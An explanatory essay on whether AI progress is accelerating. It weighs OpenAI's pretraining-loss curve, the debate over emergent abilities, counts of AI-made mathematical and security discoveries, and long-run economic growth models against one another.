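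OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks a much larger speed-up could come as soon as 2027, if AI starts to find fundamental improvements to pretraining as suddenly as it began to solve mathematics problems. The comparison seems optimistic, because a proof can be checked without a large experiment, whereas a new training method usually needs compute to test. Pachocki concedes that his field depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years.

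### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, and mentions two weaknesses in the data.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose two models are equally good and both have a total loss of 20 on the same 100 characters of code. If the older model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 25 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the newer model's tokenizer cuts it into 22, its loss per token is 0.91. The newer model looks worse only because its tokens are longer, which makes each one harder to guess. This effect could have hidden real progress during the flat years after GPT-4. It could not by itself produce the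 steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The other weakness, which OpenAI admits, is the small sample of code. Since every model is tested on the same sample, an unusually hard or easy passage affects them all and mostly cancels out. It would be worse if later training data happened to contain more code resembling the sample, because loss would then fall faster on the sample than on text in general.

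Results from other companies are a partial check on OpenAI's. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft suggests that companies with different tokenizers report loss per byte of text instead, which is the same for both models in the example above. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and 机器之心 reports that loss dropped sharply for an internal model from November. That model also scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index. A similar drop at a second company, with its own data, makes it less likely that OpenAI's recent fall is purely an artefact.

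### Models with the same loss and very different abilities

Even a perfect measurement of loss would not have shown the largest change in AI between 2023 and 2025. thezvi points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for the unusually large GPT-4.5. Yet in that period reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both began to rise faster.

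In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

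| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, although their losses differed by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

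Loss can also start falling faster without a matching speedup in benchmark scores. OpenAI's loss has been falling seven times as fast since February 2026, but the best scores on Epoch's index stayed close to their existing trend through that summer. These results don't contradict each other, because nobody knows how many points a given drop in loss should add. But the faster fall in loss doesn't show that AI is improving seven times as fast.

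Pachocki defends the theory by arguing that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out. GPT-4 could already benefit from writing out its reasoning, and o1 was a product of that. This is plausible, and it would make loss a guide to what developers *could* get out of a model. But o1 came out eighteen months after GPT-4, and the loss curve didn't predict that delay. The defence also makes the theory hard to test, because if an ability fails to appear at some level of loss, its defenders can always say that nobody has drawn it out yet.

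Loss may become a worse guide if governments or companies use it as a limit. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan worries that they would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would raise capability while leaving loss unchanged. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, although o3 is more capable.

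### The thresholds came after the abilities

Pachocki wrote OpenAI's list of levels and abilities after the abilities had appeared, although it reads like a temperature scale. He acknowledges that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which would fall where. Anyone can write such a list for a quantity that falls steadily while AI improves, and a list matching abilities to their year of release would fit just as well.

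It is also hard to tell whether lower loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics. As thezvi argues, everything about these models was improving at once, so loss and mathematical ability would have moved together even if lower loss was not the cause. OpenAI had been giving open problems to its models for more than a year, and the results came when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But that model presumably also differed from its predecessor in its later training. A cleaner test would be to give models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and compare them on the same problems.

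Pachocki deserves credit for making the 0.68–0.70 forecast in advance, but he says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. Further impressive abilities are likely over the next year whether or not loss has anything to do with them, so their arrival would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The forecast would be a much stronger test if he had named one ability and said that it would be absent at 0.74 and present at 0.69.

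The lowest achievable loss, or floor, is also unknown. OpenAI does not expect it to be zero, since nobody can predict code perfectly, but it does not know how much unpredictability its sample contains. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.3, but 44% if it is 0.6. OpenAI expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Extending the curve is therefore unreliable, because loss could level off while abilities keep improving quickly, and someone watching the curve would mistake this for a plateau in abilities.

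### Is the suddenness in the model or in the marking?

Researchers had argued about sudden abilities for years before OpenAI published its curve. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then improved abruptly at 13 billion parameters.

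Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. The table shows how pⁿ changes as p steadily improves.

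| Accuracy per step | Steps right out of 50, on average | Whole 10-step task right | Whole 50-step task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 46 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 47 | 54% | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 48 | 66% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 90% | 61% |

With partial credit, the score rises only from 45 to 49.5, but when only perfect answers count, the same improvement turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

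Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that solves 0.5% of problems will score zero on about 60% of 100-problem tests, and that score will look like a complete lack of ability.

This explains much of the suddenness, but the suddenness still matters. A 50-step proof with one wrong step is not a valid proof, and an attack on a computer system that fails at the last step does no damage. For such tasks, the harsh all-or-nothing rule is the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues showed, however, that a forecaster who knows the accuracy per step and the number of steps can predict the jump.

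The same arithmetic suggests how reasoning models could improve sharply without any change in loss. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right, then learns to notice and correct nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its effective accuracy per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 0.5% to about 60%. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and real models don't correct themselves so evenly.

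Later research found that scoring is only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on different amounts of text and compared them by loss. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a dozen tests, whatever their size. On some of those tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. These results are good evidence for Pachocki's general idea, but only among models whose training was otherwise similar. The idea can fail badly when the later training differs, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows.

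Predicting scores on particular tests has had mixed success. One set of forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters came within 2 percentage points on four standard tests and missed by 6.9 points on average on four others. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered, which fluctuates as models grow. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some predict scores directly from compute or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability, but all six require a benchmark to predict.

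Average loss can also hide an important improvement. Suppose a single number in 1,000 tokens of technical text depends on understanding the argument. A model that raises its probability for that number from 1% to 90% has learned something important, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. A comment on *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2023 paper, quotes an older version of this complaint: GPT-3 mattered because it could learn a new task from a few examples, which had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of newspaper text.

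Forecasters probably get the most useful warning from success rates that are low but not zero. In the table, the success rate on a 50-step task goes from 0.5% to 1.5% to 4.5% while most people would still say that the model can't do it. A laboratory that ran 2,000 attempts each time would see about 10 successes, then 30, then 90, and could project when the model would succeed often enough to be useful. This works only if the laboratory has already chosen the task and can tell a success from a failure. Pachocki warns that OpenAI may not be testing at all for the abilities he expects next.

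## What do famous solved problems and counts of discoveries show?

Forecasters who don't know which abilities to test for can count discoveries instead. In 2026, AI settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including one from 1859, and helped find many security flaws in widely used software. There is no longer any reasonable doubt that AI makes discoveries. It is harder to tell how much faster they are arriving, because people hear about the successes but seldom about the failed attempts.

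### Why one famous result is weak evidence about a rate

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if n points lie in a plane, and most experts believed his conjectured answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results like this an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. This result refutes the claim that AI could never make such a contribution. But a first success has to come at some point whether AI is improving steadily or faster and faster, so it hardly helps us tell which is happening.

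When a famous problem is solved also depends on how close people already were and how much effort they put in. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians were already closing in on a solution, and that Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer said everyone had agreed it would be the next of the seven to be solved. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing into the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

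Even a batch of results can be hard to interpret. On 1 August, OpenAI posted ten advances by an early version of its Astra model, each of which cost about $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The average cost per solution would be $2,000 if it tried only those ten problems, but $200,000 if it tried 1,000 and spent the same on each. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that earlier models could solve some of the same problems once somebody asked them to, so some of the results may not have needed a new model.

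### Lists, dates and attempts

To calculate a rate, someone has to list the problems in advance, date the solutions and count the attempts, which is harder than it sounds.

The largest list is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems that Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counted 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, but some of the solutions were years old and nobody had noticed them. On Christmas morning in 2025, two enthusiasts announced that AI had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

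The lists of problems also change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems whose solutions a computer can check. In March 2026 Epoch removed a problem that AI had already solved, because it had decided no solution would be worth publishing. It later dropped others, expanded the list to 50, and added a "human + AI" label for solutions that people would probably not have found without AI. These were sensible corrections, but removing a problem because it proved too easy lowers AI's score, and adding new ones gives AI more chances to score.

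Counts of attempts are the rarest kind of evidence. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that successes spread widely online while failures rarely get published. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database of attempts on Erdős problems in which AI succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on the easier problems.

First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI, avoids some of this because the companies don't choose the questions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right. In the organisers' own trials on the first batch, AI got two of ten right. The two batches had different problems, though, and ten problems are too few to give a precise success rate.

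### METR's count by field

METR made the broadest attempt to measure the rate of discovery. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for changes of slope in 22 series, taking January 2026 as the date when AI's effect might first have become visible. It counts discoveries whether or not AI contributed, which avoids arguments over credit. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

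The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The table compares how many were disclosed in 2025 and in the first part of 2026. OpenSSL is software that encrypts internet traffic, and cURL is a tool for transferring data.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to | Pace compared with 2025 | Marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11× | 46% |
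| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5× | 1% |

Not all of the additional flaws were trivial. In cURL, the number rated above "low" severity rose from 2 to 14. But across METR's sources, the more serious categories generally grew more slowly, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew far less. The security company VulnCheck found 10% more of these in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the total number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after its disclosure, so the gap between the two growth rates may narrow.

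The surge could also be temporary. Programmers had been leaving flaws in this code for decades, and AI made it easier to search for them. Once people have found most of the old flaws, the count should fall back toward the rate at which programmers create new ones, unless better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

In mathematics, METR thought an acceleration likely but hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025, though more papers need not mean more discoveries. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found little sign of faster progress in a sample of about 70,000 papers, and the number of theorems per paper had not risen. When Brand had AI models review 4,800 proofs, the error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025, which suggests that many authors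 were not yet using AI even to check their work. The comparison of proofs would have missed a change that began in 2026.

METR also dated solutions to Erdős problems by the papers that contain them. Solutions became more frequent in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain, and again in 2026, when the number credited to AI rose sharply. The unexplained rise in 2024 came before AI was contributing much, which is a good reason to distrust the dates.

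Records in optimisation showed no clear change. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. The chess engine Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware, and no gain was credited to AI. The work of multiplying two very large n × n grids of numbers grows as n to some power, and mathematicians have been lowering the best proven value of that power since 1969. Six improvements after 2010, all proved by humans, lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713.

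### Why would vulnerabilities speed up and chess engines not?

METR offered four possible explanations. People may have spent much more on AI in some fields, and some problems may suit AI better. Companies may keep discoveries secret, especially improvements to AI itself. Poor data may also hide an acceleration.

Stockfish helps narrow down these explanations. Poor data can't explain its steady progress, because a third party plays every version against the same opponent 20,000 times. Secrecy is unlikely because the program is open source. Spending could still be the explanation, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has a similar reason to improve a free chess engine. But spending is a weaker explanation for nanoGPT, since the AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had used many tokens on it with little result. The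 remaining explanation is the nature of the problem. Perhaps AI is better at searching a large space that people have neglected than at improving something many experts have already tuned.

METR also found this puzzling. In January, researchers had reported that a simple AI system improved the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. If that had been typical, the long-running series should have been rising faster by August.

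### Three solutions where the old rate predicts 1.2

The mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems since 2018. METR found 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, at a fairly steady pace. Three more came in about the first seven and a half months of 2026. Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, solved Problem 44 with GPT-5.4 Pro. The mathematicians Ma, Tang and Xu resolved Problem 90, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of Problem 100.

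At the old rate, the expected number for that period is

λ = 13/7 × 7.5/12 ≈ 1.2

If solutions arrive independently at a constant average rate, the probability of exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e⁻λ / k!

With λ = 1.2, the probability is 30% for no solutions, 36% for one, 22% for two and 12% for three or more. A result at least this good would therefore occur in about one such period in eight even if AI had changed nothing.

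The likelihood ratio is just as modest, so Green's list by itself settles little about whether the rate has risen. Exactly three solutions are 2.4 times as probable if the rate doubled as if it stayed the same, and no choice of a faster rate gets the ratio above 2.6. It would have taken five solutions to bring the probability under the old rate below 1%. If Astra's half-solution doesn't count, only two remain, and the old rate would produce at least two about a third of the time. On the other hand, mathematicians may not yet have noticed every recent solution, which would make the 2026 count too low.

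### OpenAI's 4,000 attempts

Much stronger evidence came after METR's study. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and disclosed that it had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, which makes the attempts more comparable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234. The table compares these figures with two earlier Google DeepMind efforts that Quanta describes.

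| Date | Developer | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,000 from many fields | about 234 | 6% |

The last column doesn't establish a tenfold improvement in nine months, because the problems, budgets and methods all differed. In May, DeepMind used only problems that someone had already written in a formal language. The choice of problems can greatly affect the success rate. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, compared with the 9% of October's problems on which it reported solutions or progress.

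It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the 4,000. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspected the model had generated them itself. If it did, the problems may have been unusually well suited to it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. This would also help forecasting, because OpenAI could test each later model on the same problems with the same budget and finally produce a proper series of results.

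Errors have barely affected the count so far. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. A bigger problem is that a simple total ignores differences in importance. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, while Leech and colleagues count at least three results in the whole release that would merit a Fields Medal.

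### What the famous results of the autumn add

Other, more famous results that autumn came without a count of attempts. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. It refutes two assumptions, each about how fast computers can solve a particular problem. One problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The other, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

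Computer scientists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, so the refutation matters a great deal in theory. But the running time for 3SUM now grows as n to the power 1.9992 instead of 2, which saves less than 2% for a billion numbers even if the new method has no additional overhead. A practical gain that small would hardly show on a chart of algorithmic efficiency.

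In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the counterexamples as spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

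Of these, only the Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems. METR had included that list in August but called it too sparse to use, because only one of the problems had been solved, in 2002–2003. By early December two more had been solved, Navier–Stokes and Riemann. At the earlier rate of one solution in about 25 years, the expected number in the first eleven months of 2026 is 0.036, and the Poisson probability of two or more is about 1 in 1,600. A rate estimated from one solution is unreliable, but tripling it still gives a probability of only about 1 in 180. But the two solutions weren't fully independent, because news of Anthropic's work prompted OpenAI to try.

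Together, the results make luck a much less plausible explanation than any single result could. Mathematicians had been close to solving Navier–Stokes, but not the Riemann hypothesis. Until October, nobody had been able to rule out exceptions to it in any strip of fixed width, as Leech and colleagues explain. The results also come from several unrelated fields and two companies.

The cluster is more surprising if fewer problems would have counted as famous. AI Impacts' base rate gave a mathematical conjecture about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. There were four solutions in three months, counting the October refutations as one. At the base rate, the probability of four or more in that time would be below 1 in 50,000 among 100 equally famous problems, and about 6% among 1,000. There are surely not 1,000 open problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, so the rate of solutions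 has almost certainly risen.

The rise could still be either a single jump or a lasting change of slope. Mathematicians have accumulated open problems for more than a century. A new model can solve the ones within its reach in a few months, and then the count of new solutions may drop until a better model arrives. OpenAI says its models began to solve open problems once pretraining loss had fallen to about 0.76, which is also consistent with crossing a threshold.

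### How far does success in mathematics carry over?

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that in 2021, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Progress from there to the Riemann hypothesis in five years is a strong reason to take seriously the possibility of similar gains in other work that a computer can check.

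But METR's optimisation series show that easy checking isn't enough for AI to succeed. A computer can measure a chess engine's strength or a training run's speed, yet neither improved noticeably faster. AI's success probably also depends on how much people spend on a problem, how much earlier experts left undiscovered, and how much each attempt costs.

Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything people care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying computer-checked proof and found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the checked proof does solve the problem, but people had to notice that the paper contained something else. Mathematicians told NPR that they had so far learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. If the purpose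 of a proof is to give people ideas they can use elsewhere, counting solved problems overstates progress.

A further obstacle in most sciences is that ideas need testing in the physical world. Brand thinks this may be hard to speed up, and that scientists also have limited attention for understanding what AI produces. Better simulations could help with testing, and AI that explains its results well could make them take less attention to understand.

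The public series closest to AI research is probably nanoGPT, where testing each idea requires a training run. It had shown no clear acceleration by August, although METR later concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI probably responsible for much of the gain. Both findings could be true if companies keep their best methods secret, or if AI helps a large research programme more than a small, heavily tuned contest. If secrecy is the reason, public counts of discoveries will be least informative about AI research, where an acceleration would matter most.

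## Do growth, productivity and markets show a trend, a past jump or a coming one?

A discovery changes the world only by changing what people make and how they live, and economic statistics should eventually show those changes. Economists have estimated world output back to before the invention of farming, so they can ask whether growth has been speeding up all along or sped up once and then stopped. Recent figures on productivity and investment may show whether AI already has an effect, and interest rates may show whether investors expect one.

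### A growth curve that reaches infinity

In a hyperbolic model, unlike an exponential one, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is output, t is time, and a and b are positive constants. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, and if b is 0, the growth is ordinary exponential growth. Starting from output Y₀, the solution is

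Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(abY₀^b), when output becomes infinite. That time equals 1/(b × g), where g is the initial growth rate. With b = 0.55 and initial growth of 3.5% a year, output doubles in 16.5 years, then in another 11.2, then in another 7.7, and infinitely many doublings fit into 52 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. David Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

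The joke is based on a serious idea about why growth might speed up. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something and that anyone can copy an invention, so a larger population improves technology faster. He also assumed, following Malthus, that better technology soon leads to more people rather than higher incomes. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. In his data, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher.

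Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the people of Flinders Island had died out. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology, followed on both measures by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The chance of the two rankings matching by luck across these four regions was 1 in 24. This is decent evidence that more people produce more ideas, though the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

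In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and obtained a b of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

He didn't believe in infinite output, but he thought the result was informative about standard growth theory. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1, and so does output. If people double the first three, output doubles, as if they had built a second copy of the economy. If they double technology too, output quadruples. They now have four times as much to reinvest, so each input goes from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The economist Robert Solow's textbook model avoids this acceleration and produces steady growth because it assumes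 that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever anybody spends on research.

The model fits recent history badly, though. When it is fitted only to earlier data, its predictions are too low for output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and too high for growth since 1990. By the formula above, if output were on course to become infinite 28 years after 2019, it should already have been growing by about 6.5% a year, leaving out the random shocks. It had actually doubled since 2000, which is 3.7% a year. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doubling time shrinks from 1,000 years to 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, then lengthens to 20 years and more. One commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion, argued that fast and slow periods tend to persist, and that Roodman's date should therefore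 be at least 20 to 40 years later.

### Was there only one jump?

The other readings of the same history involve jumps. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes it as three periods of ordinary exponential growth. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and is heading toward doubling every 6.3 years under industry. This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but it had more parameters to adjust. If the next period speeds up growth as much as the earlier ones did, output will double about every two weeks. That forecast rests on only three examples, and the world economy has so far shown little sign of approaching even the 6.3-year doubling.

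In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel thinks the data fit a single jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long acceleration. His main complaint about the data is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

In Kremer's table, changing one population estimate by a factor of 1.5 is enough to turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. The table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averaged 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% from then to 1500. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%. Nobody knows the ancient world's population to within a factor of 1.5. Statistical tests don't solve this problem. Kremer ran a Chow test for a break in 1800 and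 found none in his full series, but he could find one if he dropped the years after 1960.

Paul Christiano, who also argued for gradual AI progress, accepted in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He thought this weakened the case for long-run acceleration but did little to support the alternative. Growth clearly kept accelerating for centuries after 1500, where the data are better, and a model with three separate growth rates fits that period very poorly. Garfinkel prefers a less tidy alternative than Hanson's, in which growth before industrialization may have been irregular and hard to describe but stayed under some rough ceiling.

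Roodman also replied, in another comment, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, while any b above 0 still leads to infinity. But he was open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, and thought there was a significant chance that all of them were in the past. Karnofsky, whose essays on the most important century used the accelerating pattern, called the fit reasonable but ambiguous in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

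For AI, the three readings differ mainly in how they treat the slowdown since the 1970s. The hyperbolic reading has to explain it, usually by noting that richer people stopped having more children, so more output no longer led to more inventors. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth this way. AI that does research could restore the feedback between output and invention, since companies can turn revenue into more AI much faster than parents can raise children. If there was only one jump, steady growth is normal and the past gives little reason to expect another. Hanson's periods suggest that the next change would be large and that the growth rate would give little warning of it.

 

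None of these readings deserves much weight, because the ancient figures are too poor to tell the three apart. The part of the argument that matters most for AI doesn't need those figures. If people can produce everything that production requires, including researchers, growth should speed up. Whether AI can stand in for researchers depends on what AI can do, which Bronze Age population estimates can't show.

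### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) looked for warning signs in modern statistics. He defined a singularity as growth that keeps getting faster and set the threshold at 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and the like. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other when relative costs change. Output growth is roughly

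s × (growth in the amount of capital + growth in its quality) + (1 − s) × growth in labour

where s is capital's share of income. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, s falls toward 0 and growth sinks to the pace of the workforce. If it is above 1, s rises toward 1. The economy then consists of machines making better machines, and growth accelerates without limit even though the machines improve at a constant rate. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years.

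The model implies six signs to look for. The findings below come from the version of the paper that Nordhaus first circulated in 2015, with data ending around 2013. The last column uses the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 American indicators and was current to 1 July 2026.

| Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
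| Productivity grows faster | Failed: growth had slowed | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Passed: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Still rising on its old trend |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Failed: the fall had slowed | Not tracked |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Failed: it had grown slightly slower | Not tracked |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Passed, but slowly | Software and research still rising, and equipment back to its level of the early 2000s |
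| Wages grow faster | Failed: growth had slowed | Not tracked |

A seventh test was whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, which would speed up overall growth. They had slightly tended to do the opposite. Even the two tests that passed suggested that rapid growth was far off. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% a year once capital's share passes 80%, which would happen around 2100 if the share kept rising at its recent pace.

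Stanford rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence for a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees no decisive evidence overall. The strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both ratings depend heavily on the method. Stanford compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a series that has kept rising at the same rate since the 1990s can score as strong evidence. An indicator also counts as at least mild evidence if it lands in the top fifth of its simulated range, and about 2.4 of the 12 should land there by chance even if nothing has happened.

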